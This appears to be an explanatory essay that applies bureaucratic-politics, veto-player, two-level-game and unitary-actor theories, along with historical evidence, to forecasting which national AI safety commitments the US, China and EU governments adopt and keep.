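# Predicting national AI safety commitments from rivalries among state agencies

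## What is a national AI safety commitment, and which agencies have a say in it?

Governments have begun to promise publicly that they will test powerful AI models before release, warn each other of incidents, keep people in charge of weapons and enforce safety rules on companies. One way to forecast which of these promises a state will make, and which it will keep, is to treat the state as a single actor with a single interest. Another is to look at the foreign ministries, militaries, economic planners and regulators inside the state, which often want different things, and expect their conflicts to shape the result.

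A promise from November 2026 shows why people look at the agencies within a state. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, just back from a summit in Shenzhen, told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Defense Department, not the Treasury, has the weapons and commands the people who use them. Seven weeks before Bessent's interview, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to pull together American drone operations, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (2026). Ten days after the interview, the project's leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines for setting up the command,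 which Vincent described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

The two policies are compatible, since a drone command can keep a person involved in every decision. But neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The official who announced the pledge also can't order anyone to carry it out.

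### Making a commitment and keeping it

An AI safety commitment is a public undertaking by a government to limit, test, report on or supervise AI because of its dangers. It can be a law, an order, a treaty, a declaration or an agreement between leaders. The definition excludes company promises and most of what governments do about AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of more than 700 national AI policy initiatives in 60 countries and territories by 2021. A research fund or a data-centre subsidy would count as an initiative but not as a safety commitment. The dangers need not be ones that every government recognises. Chinese regulators, for example, treat some political speech as a danger, and their rules for AI output cover it alongside fraud and cyberattacks.

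A government makes a commitment by adopting it and keeps it by carrying it out, which takes staff, money, detailed rules and meeting deadlines. It can adopt a commitment and soon fail to keep it. On June 2, 2026, US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump made the commitment by signing the order, but to keep it, officials still had to build a classified test, persuade companies to take part and find the money, because the order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations."

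By late August, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, had a key role in a testing programme. The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders could therefore confirm that the programme was running, but not whether it covered the models that mattered.

Money and staff are easier to observe. The Commerce Department's small testing centre was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 was called CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings. This suggests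 that a commitment that depended on the centre alone would be fragile, though it doesn't prove that the centre had stopped testing.

Vague promises are easy to make and hard to break. If "involved" can mean that an officer approved a mission hours before a drone chose its target, almost any military could claim to honour the Shenzhen pledge. A conflict between agencies can therefore affect the wording of a promise as well as whether a government adopts or keeps it, and a forecast that only counts signatures would miss this.

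### Four types of commitment

Tallberg and colleagues classify AI rules partly by whether they cover many policy areas or just one, and whether they are hard law, such as a statute or treaty, or soft law, such as a declaration or guideline. Those distinctions matter for how tightly a promise binds. To work out which agency can deliver or block a promise, it is more useful to ask whose behaviour has to change.

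- **Domestic rules** bind companies, and a regulator enforces them. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the first international legally binding regulation of AI.
- **Pre-release testing** needs people who can examine a model and a developer that lets them in. The Commerce centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST is the standards institute that houses the centre.
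- **Diplomatic pledges** are promises to another government. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Someone at home then has to detect incidents and be willing to report them to a rival.
- **Military limits** bind the government's own armed forces. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

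Commitments often fit more than one of these categories. China's internet regulator requires developers of large language models to undergo a security assessment, which is both a domestic rule and a test. The Shenzhen pledge came out of diplomacy but concerns military behaviour, so it belongs with the military limits.

### Who does what

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, from around mid-2026, is the fullest account of the American and Chinese agencies. It lists five functions needed to govern the most capable models: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and political authorisation. No agency in either country performs all five. Asia Society calls the central problem an expertise-authority gap, in which the bodies that can test AI models can't act on the results because that power belongs to bodies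 without the skill.

| | Body | What it does on AI | What it usually wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and public AI services | Control of information |
| | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, steers investment and computing infrastructure | Growth, self-reliance |
| | Industry ministry | Industrial policy, technical standards | Strong Chinese companies |
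| | Science ministry | Research funding, innovation policy | Scientific progress |
| | Foreign ministry | Speaks for China in AI talks | Agreements, international standing |
| | Public security and state security ministries | Policing of networks, cybercrime, intelligence | Domestic order, secrecy |
| | People's Liberation Army | Military AI | Military advantage |
| **US** | State Department | Diplomacy, arms control | Agreements, strategic stability |
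| | Defense Department | Buys and uses military AI | Freedom to operate |
| | Commerce Department and its testing centre | Standards, export controls, voluntary model tests | Competitive industry, technical access |
| | Treasury | Leads the trade talks that produced the AI dialogue with China | Economic and financial security |
| | National Security Agency | Cyber intelligence and defence; decides which models the June order covers | Access to models, secrecy |
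| | White House offices | Coordinate cyber, science and AI policy | The president's agenda |
| **EU** | European Commission departments | Propose laws; the AI Office supervises general-purpose models | Common European rules, each department's own remit |
| | National ministries in the Council | Amend and adopt laws with Parliament | National industry, police and security powers |
| | European Parliament | Amends and adopts laws with the Council | Rights, public protection, visibility |
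| | National regulators | Enforce much of the AI Act in their own countries | Clear duties, enough staff |

The American entries are the least settled, and a forecaster using an organisation chart from May would have had to redraw it twice by early November. Asia Society considers the Commerce centre to have the most model-testing expertise in the US government. Yet under the June order, the NSA's director decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model" (a frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time). The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA design the programme in consultation with Commerce. The Energy Department is not among the main agencies, though its nuclear laboratories have run classified tests on the AI company Anthropic's models since April 2024. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred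 name for AI, to coordinate federal policy, as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By early November, the Commerce centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

China's organization chart changes less visibly, but formal rank can be misleading there too. The foreign ministry can agree to broad principles with other countries but cannot direct the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission or the army. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, ministers and members of the European Parliament negotiate them, and the Commission and national authorities share enforcement. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, so limits on AI in European weapons must come from national governments or treaties.

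### What agencies usually want, and why

Agencies tend to favour policies that help them do the job their superiors judge them on. A foreign ministry's job is to reach agreements, and the burdens of those agreements usually fall on other bodies. A military's job is to win wars. Military leaders see a limit on autonomous weapons as a restriction that an enemy may ignore, and inspections could expose their secrets. But they also have reasons to accept some limits, since no commander wants a weapon that picks the wrong target.

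Economic planners and industry ministries get credit for investment and growth, which makes them wary of rules that slow companies down. Regulators get the blame when a product they supervise causes harm, so they tend to favour checks before release and a wider remit for themselves. The position of intelligence agencies is harder to predict. The NSA both defends networks and breaks into them, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for either purpose. The NSA wants access to all models, which it could use to support serious safety testing while keeping the results secret.

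A president's or prime minister's office, by contrast, wants to control the agenda and avoid embarrassment. It can care a great deal about AI safety in the month after an incident and very little six months later.

These are only tendencies, and the exceptions are large enough to make a careless forecast wrong. The Commerce centre's history suggests a safety body, and its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does include testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But the mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards. The Treasury is an exception because it is a finance ministry that has promoted a safety measure. In September 2026 Bessent, who was running the trade talks with China, used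 them to propose that the two countries notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to ABC News, in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Forecasters need to infer what a particular agency wants from its mandate, budget and recent conduct, because its label supports only a first guess.

### Two explanations, and what it means to predict

The unitary-actor model treats a state as one decision-maker choosing what best serves its interests. On this view, officials' disagreements don't affect the outcome, because the government ends up weighing what the country as a whole would gain and lose. Washington and Beijing would agree to warn each other of AI incidents because both would lose from a misunderstanding, but they would keep the promise loose because neither wants to expose its systems to a rival. The model can explain the Shenzhen pledge without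 considering the Treasury and the Pentagon, because both countries gave up little by making a vague promise. An analyst would forecast the next commitment from the technology race, the danger and what the other side is likely to do.

Bureaucratic politics, the alternative that the political scientist Graham Allison did most to popularize, treats state action as the result of bargaining among officials and agencies with different interests and powers. That bargaining may produce a compromise that none of them would have chosen. On this view, it matters a great deal that the Treasury announced a pledge that the Pentagon has to carry out. An analyst would ask who took part in the talks, who could refuse, and whether the agency responsible for carrying it out ever wanted the pledge. A head of government can settle or bypass a dispute among agencies, which is called a leader override, but the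 agencies still have to implement the decision.

Much writing on AI diplomacy doesn't choose between these views. Natorski, for example, argues that states, rather than companies or civil society, keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out soft-law commitments. Even if that is right, it leaves open who decides within the state.

Both explanations are easy to apply after the fact. Agencies disagree so often that a researcher who starts from a failed commitment and looks for a quarrel will usually find one. Suppose that 12 of 20 commitments faced open agency rivalry (observable conflict over a policy's content or over who controls it) and that 9 of those 12 lapsed. Each of the nine would make a convincing case study. But if 6 of the 8 commitments without visible rivalry also lapsed, the failure rate is 75 percent in both groups, and knowing about the rivalry would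 not have helped predict the outcome.

For rivalry to predict a commitment, evidence of the conflict has to exist before the outcome, and someone has to say in advance what should follow from it. That forecast also has to be more accurate than one based only on national interests and the leader's stated wishes. Asia Society came fairly close to such a forecast. Before the September agreement on an incident channel, it argued that endorsement by leaders, without agencies able to test models and authorise follow-through, "produces a channel rather than a process." It added that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental. Unlike most accounts of bureaucratic infighting, this claim was made before the outcome and could turn out wrong. Scoring it would still require deciding what counts as a process and by what date one should exist.

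## What do the two kinds of theory predict, and where do they differ?

Kenneth Waltz's 1979 book is a standard source for the unitary-actor model. According to Clayton's *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Waltz took states to be the main actors in world politics and survival to be their first priority. Theorists like Waltz accept that governments contain ministries, but they expect competition between states to push them towards similar behaviour whatever their ministries think.

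Analysts often reason in the opposite direction, from a government's actions to its goals. After Soviet missiles were found in Cuba in 1962, two American specialists noted that the Soviet Union had sent more missiles, and more expensive ones, than it needed to defend the island, and concluded that it wanted to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons. Graham Allison used this case to show how most experts thought about foreign policy, and warned that an imaginative analyst can find a goal to fit almost anything a government does. A forecaster has to specify the goals first and then work out which actions they predict, and a simple game is a good way to do that.

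### A race between two states

Suppose two states decide each year whether to require their AI companies to finish strict safety tests before releasing frontier models. Requiring the tests counts as restraint, and waiving them counts as racing. The payoffs below are illustrative. Each pair lists State A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
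| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

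Mutual restraint can become stable if the states expect to keep playing. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and then races forever. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Restraining forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Racing brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when *w* is at least ½, which is the gain from cheating (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs from racing alone and racing together (5 − 1).

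This calculation assumes B notices the cheating within a year. If B needs three years to notice, A collects 5 three times before the punishment starts, and *w* has to reach about 0.79. The same two governments could therefore keep a promise that outsiders can check quickly but break one that outsiders can't. A unitary-actor analyst would expect firm commitments on things that are easy to observe, such as published test results, and loose ones on secret military software.

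The predictions also depend on how much a state gains by racing alone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that states which drop safety rules to win the AI race all end up less secure. One premise is that technological leads don't last: the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. On this premise, the game's payoff of 5 for racing alone is too high. If the true figure is 2, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint and is stable even in a single round. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Each state should then restrain only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so, which makes reassurance valuable. But benchmark gaps are weak evidence about the value of a lead. A few months could be worth a great deal to a state that expects AI to speed up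 AI development.

Bendor and Hammond (1992) complained in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that Allison left most of this strategic reasoning out of his version of the unitary-actor model. They describe two other games that make the model's forecasts less definite. In chicken, a collision is the worst outcome for both sides, and there are two equilibria, each with one side pushing ahead and the other giving way. A forecaster who knows only that both sides are rational can't predict which one will yield. In their inspection game, one state decides how closely to inspect and the other decides whether to cheat. Close inspection deters cheating. But once nobody is cheating, close inspection isn't worth the effort, and once inspections become casual, cheating becomes worthwhile again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable. A government that inspects closely only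 some of the time may be playing this game well, and an analyst who blamed every lapse on feuding agencies would misread it.

### Allison's routines and bargains

Allison set out two alternatives to the unitary-actor model, which he called the rational actor, in a 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 book about the Cuban missile crisis. One was bureaucratic politics. The other was an organisational process model, which explains what a government does as the output of large organisations following their routines. Bernstein notes in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Allison and Philip Zelikow renamed the organisational model "organizational behavior" in their revised edition of 1999.

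An episode from the Cuban missile crisis shows how routines work. On October 4, 1962, US officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. In Allison's account, the State Department spent part of that time pressing for a less risky option, while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly.

President Kennedy's advisers then asked about a small air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force drew up a plan for as many as 500 sorties, partly because its planners had classed the missiles as mobile. The following week, civilian experts worked out that moving the missiles would take six days. Kennedy could choose only among the options that organisations had prepared for him.

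Forecasting from routines is easy because next year should look like this year, with small changes. Allison thought projects were likely to go wrong when several organisations had to coordinate precisely, or when an agency got a job for which it had no procedure. Testing frontier models before release has both problems. On this view, the small budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre is a better guide to next year's testing than the wording of a presidential order. Allison expected sudden change only after a major crisis.

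The bureaucratic politics model adds the assumption that officials want different things. Its best-known proposition is "where you stand depends on where you sit", which means that people tend to see a problem from the point of view of their job.

Allison also noted that an official who wants several agencies to back a decision often has to keep the wording loose, so that each can support it for its own reasons. But the same official needs clear wording to make reluctant agencies carry the decision out. Vague wording that helps get a commitment adopted can therefore make it harder to keep.

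Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon, did the most to spell out what agencies want. In 1972 he and Allison wrote that senior officials care mainly about the health of their organisation, which depends on "maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities" (quoted in Clayton). Clayton points out that this closely resembles Waltz's account of states, applied to agencies within a state.

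Halperin's 1974 book on bureaucratic politics added that agencies defend what their members see as their essential work, and that they often value autonomy more than money. Allison gave the example of Kennedy's first defence budget, which gave the US Air Force about 4 percent more money. The Air Force still protested because its share of military spending had fallen. By the same logic, an AI regulator might oppose a law that gave it more staff but handed final approval of models to a rival agency.

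Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, studied "missionary" institutions, which governments create to promote an idea, and argued that they face a trade-off between surviving and thriving. Insulation from other agencies makes them more likely to survive. An AI safety institute fits the description of a missionary institution fairly well. Outside the big departments, it may keep its mission but have few people acting on its findings, whereas working inside one may give it more influence but change its mission.

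### Two tables, and vetoes at one of them

Allison wrote much less about negotiations between two divided governments. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described these as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with domestic agencies, parties and interest groups at another. Any agreement then needs ratification at home. Putnam used "ratification" for any decision needed to endorse or carry out the agreement, with or without a vote. A defence ministry therefore has a say in ratification if it can quietly decline to open its laboratories.

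A state's win-set is the set of agreements that all the necessary players at home would prefer to the existing situation. Two states can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so small win-sets make deals less likely. But a small win-set also gives a negotiator an excuse to refuse concessions. American officials negotiating the Panama Canal treaty, for example, warned the Panamanians that the text would have to satisfy 67 senators. The tactic is risky because if the win-set shrinks too far, it no longer overlaps with the other state's.

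Putnam separates two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is when a government could keep its word but chooses not to. In involuntary defection, the negotiator intended to keep the promise but can't get the people at home to carry it out. For example, American trade negotiators agreed in the 1960s to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to abolish it. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, and a government that has changed its mind has a good reason to blame somebody at home.

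Conflict within a government can help an international agreement as well as obstruct it. At the Bonn economic summit in 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other governments were demanding, and the foreign pressure helped it win at home. The governments fulfilled nearly all of these pledges. If West Germany and Japan had been united behind their cautious finance ministries, there would probably have been no deal.

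Putnam shows the logic with a voting example. Suppose a deal has two possible versions, A and B. Of the people who must approve it, 45 percent would accept only A, 45 percent would accept only B, and 10 percent prefer B but would also accept A. Each version has 55 percent support against no deal, so the negotiator can agree to either one. Now suppose instead that 90 percent would accept only A, and the other 10 percent again prefer B but would also accept A. Only A can pass, so the negotiator has less room than in the divided country.

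That result depends on majority voting. If every group has a veto, the divided country can't approve either version, while the more united one can still approve A. So internal division can widen the range of possible agreements under majority voting and eliminate it under a veto rule. Ministries seldom settle disputes by majority vote, so the veto rule is more relevant to most AI policy.

George Tsebelis developed the general theory of such vetoes, most fully in his 2002 book *Veto Players*. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Adding a veto player can shrink the range of changes that everyone accepts but can't widen it, and the range also tends to shrink as the players' preferences move apart. A new player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference, at least when the players disagree about only one issue. So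 counting agencies is a poor way to measure obstruction. The theory also implies that a law passed by many players with very different preferences will be hard to repeal, even if nobody enforces it well.

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found something close to vetoes in Chinese energy policy, even though no ministry in China can openly defy the top leadership. In their 1988 book *Policy Making in China*, they reported that ministries and provinces of the same rank couldn't give each other binding orders, so officials had to bargain for consent or push the dispute up to leaders who had little time for it. Scholars came to call this "fragmented authoritarianism," in which authority is concentrated at the very top and the many bodies below have to negotiate with one another.

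For Chinese AI rules, the theory predicts slow drafting, general wording and uneven enforcement, unless a top leader takes a direct interest. Its evidence came mostly from large economic projects in the 1980s. Xi Jinping has concentrated power a good deal since then, and the army and the censors may never have worked the way the energy ministries did. The theory gives researchers a reason to look for bargaining in Beijing, but it can't show that bargaining decided any particular rule.

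### How a government can sign 6 and deliver 3

To compare these theories, suppose a government is considering an agreement to let foreign inspectors examine its military AI systems. The agreement's strictness can range from 0 (no access) to 10 (unrestricted access), and the existing level is 2. Each player has an ideal level and accepts a proposal only if it is closer to that ideal than 2 is. The military's ideal is 3, one step from the existing level, so it accepts anything above 2 and below 4.

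| Player | Ideal level | Levels it accepts in place of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 3 | Above 2 and below 4 |
| Economic planner | 4 | Above 2 and below 6 |
| Leader | 6 | Above 2 and below 10 |
| Regulator | 7 | Above 2, up to 10 |
| Foreign ministry | 8 | Above 2, up to 10 |

If all four agencies must agree, only levels between 2 and 4 can pass. The leader would like 6 but has to settle for just under 4. Only the military's veto affects this result. The range would still be 2 to 4 if the planner, the regulator and the foreign ministry had no vetoes, and a long public dispute between the regulator and the foreign ministry would not change it. A forecaster therefore needs to find the agency that is most satisfied with the existing situation, which may not be the most vocal one.

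The existing level matters too. If it had been 0, the military would have accepted anything below 6, because even it wants some inspections. A country with no inspections could therefore agree to a stricter system than a country with weak ones. An accident can have a similar effect by making the existing situation look worse to the most reluctant player. Putnam calls this a rise in the cost of no agreement.

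If the leader can override the agencies, the leader picks 6 over the military's objections. The planner has no reason to take a side, since 6 and 2 are equally far from its ideal. A unitary-actor analyst who treated the leader's wishes as the national interest would also have forecast 6, so the text of a commitment made after an override doesn't help us choose between the theories.

The theories differ in what they predict once someone has to carry out the agreement. Suppose the signed text requires level 6 and the job goes to the military, which controls the sites, the escorts and the list of systems that count as AI. The military would like to deliver 3. The leader can force it to do more, but that takes time and political capital. Suppose also that the leader loses one point for each level of shortfall. If forcing a correction also means losing one point, the leader will tolerate a shortfall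 of 1, and the military can deliver 5. If it means losing three points or more, as it easily could for a head of government with many other problems, the military can deliver 3 and expect no correction. It can still truthfully report that inspections have become stricter, even though the text requires 6.

A unitary-actor analyst could reply that the state may have wanted 3 all along and signed 6 to win applause or constrain the other side. That explanation and agency rivalry both fit a signed 6 and a delivered 3, so the shortfall alone can't show which is right.

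The two kinds of theory make different predictions about other evidence. If the military caused the shortfall, giving the job to the regulator, whose ideal is 7, should raise the level to 6 or a little more. If the state as a whole wanted 3, changing the agency should make little difference. A leader who was bluffing has no reason to complain about delays, replace officials or pay for more inspectors, but a leader whose orders the military is ignoring has reason to do all three, at least when the burden is bearable.

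### Objections to the agency theories

The obvious objection is that presidents are in charge. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) wrote that "the President chooses most of the important players and sets the rules" (quoted in Bendor and Hammond). Krasner added that agencies stay alert to the president's values even when the president isn't watching, because defying those values can bring punishment. If that is right, much of what looks like bargaining among agencies is their attempt to guess what the president wants.

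Robert Art also argued in 1973 that bargaining explains little when senior officials share an outlook, as he thought they did when the United States intervened in Korea and the Dominican Republic. When they disagree, he argued, the president gains freedom because any choice will have some support. This is nearly the opposite of the veto-player prediction. On Art's view, open rivalry over AI policy would make it easier for a leader to impose a decision, and a forecaster would be wrong to read it as a sign of deadlock.

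Bendor and Hammond think the missile crisis itself supports Krasner and Art's view. Allison offered no evidence that Kennedy preferred another option to the blockade he ordered, and Kennedy's advisers seem to have believed that the decision was his.

The best reply is that leaders can overrule agencies only on issues they pay attention to. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and top aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. They add that an agency can resist if it has strong supporters outside the executive, such as in Congress, or knows things the president doesn't.

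This reply narrows the theory considerably, but the narrower version is still useful for AI commitments. Leaders give an agreement their full attention when they sign it, but they are much less likely to be paying attention eighteen months later, when somebody has to decide which models the inspectors may see. Krasner and Art are therefore more likely to be right about how states make commitments than about how they keep them.

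Critics have also complained that Allison's models are too loose to test. Bendor and Hammond found it hard to tell what the bureaucratic politics model assumes, and they thought that several of its propositions don't follow from its assumptions. The model also includes almost every influence on a decision, down to the personalities of the people involved, and they argued that "a model that includes everything explains nothing." Bernstein concluded that the 1999 edition left some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

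Bendor and Hammond distinguish between officials who want different things and officials who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Evidence can settle the second kind of dispute. For example, a regulator and a planner who both want safe growth might stop arguing once they see test results. Bendor and Hammond also distinguish disagreement from poor coordination. Agencies that agree about everything can still fail to coordinate because each has only some of the relevant information, so a late testing programme is not proof of rivalry.

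They also argue that Allison used such a weak version of the rational actor model that it was almost bound to lose. A fair comparison has to use a version with repeated play, uncertainty and slow detection, like the race game above.

Theorists can answer the charge of looseness by writing down a few assumptions and accepting what follows from them, as in the inspection example. But the ideal points in that example are made up. A forecaster would have to estimate them for a real government before the decision, from evidence that agencies have reasons to hide.

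The evidence also counts against the proposition that officials' views depend on the posts they hold. David Welch, reviewing the field in 1992, concluded that an official's position is a poor predictor of what he or she will want. Bendor and Hammond mention a counterexample in Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who at first took a relatively dovish line on the Cuban missiles while many of the officers under him wanted force. Allison could reply that he had claimed high reliability only for matters such as budgets and procurement, and had said that people bring their own convictions to a job. But if any stance can be attributed to either the job or the person, the theory rules nothing out. This is another reason to judge an agency by its recent conduct rather than its label.

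Putnam's theory has critics as well. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenged it with new archival research on the talks over Vietnam. The theory's basic model also makes a questionable assumption, that the negotiator has no preferences and simply wants a deal that people at home will accept. Putnam adopts this assumption for simplicity and drops it later in the article. A leader may dislike an AI agreement that every ministry would accept, and then a large win-set won't produce a commitment.

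### The rival predictions side by side

The table compares the theories on the four things a forecaster would want to know about a commitment. Fragmented authoritarianism shares a column with veto-player theory because it makes similar predictions for the bodies below China's top leadership. The last column shows how much the theories disagree. Timing is a weak test because every theory allows for a burst of activity after a serious accident. Content is a good test only when the leader hasn't overruled the agencies. The theories disagree most about whether a commitment will be kept, since only the unitary-actor model implies that it doesn't matter which agency carries it out.

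| | Unitary actor | Organisational process | Bureaucratic politics, veto players and fragmented authoritarianism | Two-level game | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Whatever best serves the state, given what its rival will do | Something close to what agencies already do | What the most reluctant veto player will accept, or the leader's choice after an override | Something inside the win-sets of both states | **Yes**, unless the leader overrides |
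| **Timing** | When the danger, the technology or the rival's behaviour changes | Slowly, except after a major failure | When a veto player changes its mind or loses its veto, or when the leader steps in | When the cost of no deal rises, or foreign pressure helps a minority at home | **Partly**: all allow for action after an accident |
| **Vagueness** | Vague on points that the other state can't check, or where the state wants to keep its options open | Vague where no agency has a procedure | Vague on points where agencies at home disagree | Vague where clear wording would lose support in either state | **Partly**: all allow for vague texts, but on different points |
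| **Keeping** | The state keeps it while that pays, whichever agency is responsible | Agencies keep the parts that fit their existing staff and routines | Delivery drifts towards what the responsible agency wants, unless the leader keeps watching | A sincere leader may fail to deliver because players at home refuse | **Yes**, most sharply |

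## Has agency rivalry predicted arms control and other commitments before?

*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes, 1994) found statistical evidence against the bureaucratic politics model in budgets and procurement, the areas where Allison had made his strongest claims for it.

### Admirals and their budgets

Rhodes chose the US Navy because it looked like an easy case for the model. Naval officers belong to three competing communities, known as unions: aviators, submariners and surface sailors. The chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer, comes from one of them and has more say than anyone else over which ships and aircraft the Navy buys. Insiders had long described these decisions as a fight among the unions. If they were right, aircraft should have received more of the budget whenever an aviator was in charge.

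Rhodes looked at aircraft's share of the procurement budget from 1956 to 1988, the tonnage of new ships of each type from 1953 to 1988, and changes in the make-up of the fleet from 1950 to 1986. The regressions compared years under chiefs from different unions, and most also allowed for wars and long-term trends. The chief's union made no significant difference to the aircraft budget, which declined slowly over time. Chiefs who were submariners built fewer surface warships, but not more submarines.

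Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who ran the Navy in the early 1970s, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation. Aircraft got an average of 34.5 percent of the procurement budget under Zumwalt and 35.5 percent under the three chiefs before him, a difference well within normal variation. They got only 31.6 percent under his immediate predecessor, an aviator. Rhodes concluded that "knowledge of bureaucratic interests and power does not permit us to predict outcomes." Ideas about what navies are for, such as the historian Alfred Thayer Mahan's picture of great battle fleets, better explained the changes.

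This is strong evidence against forecasting from an official's background, but it has limits. Only about ten men ran the Navy over the 33 annual budgets studied, so the effective sample is smaller than 33. The submariners among them all served in the 1980s, which makes it hard to separate their influence from that of the period. The split of the money could also have stayed steady because the unions accepted fixed shares to avoid fighting every year. Finally, all three unions answered to the same chief, whereas a foreign ministry and a defence ministry have no shared superior below the head of government to settle their disputes.

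### Agencies as a source of information

Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) addresses the different question of why leaders start international crises that go badly for them. By Jost's count, states have fallen short of their goals in over half of the crises they initiated since the Second World War.

Jost argues that it depends on the rules connecting leaders with their diplomats, soldiers and spies. In an integrated system, officials can reach the leader and share information with each other, which lets them catch each other's mistakes. In a siloed system, they report to the leader but not to other agencies, so bad advice goes unchallenged. A fragmented system keeps them out of the leader's decisions and gives them less reason to gather good information.

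Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. Leaders with integrated institutions achieved their goals in crises more often than other leaders. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro's (2025) review of Jost's book, reports that the design of these institutions was also a better predictor than whether the country was a democracy.

In the case studies, the same country did better or worse as its institutions changed. In 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan, Mao Zedong let officials from different agencies join the discussion. By 1969 Mao had shut them out and believed that ambushing Soviet troops on the border would ease tensions with Moscow. Chinese diplomats doubted how serious the Soviet threat was but had no effective way to tell him. In India, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined defence advisers before the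 1962 war with China, but the National Security Council that India later created helped it avoid missteps in its 2001–02 crisis with Pakistan.

These findings make it harder to treat rivalry as a bad sign. Agencies that argue in front of the leader may be helping the leader, and a government may show no open disagreement because it doesn't allow any. A forecaster who counted public quarrels against a government could easily rank a well-run one below a badly run one.

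The cross-national result doesn't show that integration alone causes success, because leaders choose these institutions. Jost finds that they avoid integrated ones when they think officials could damage them politically. A leader who fears a coup may make bad decisions for other reasons. Mastro also points out that officials often lack good information, and that leaders can misread accurate reports because of what they already believe.

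The bigger limitation is that Jost explains misjudgement in crises, not treaties. A leader deciding whether to start a conflict needs accurate information, but one who has signed an agreement needs the agencies to carry it out. The defence ministry may refuse to open its laboratories even if the leader knows exactly what it thinks.

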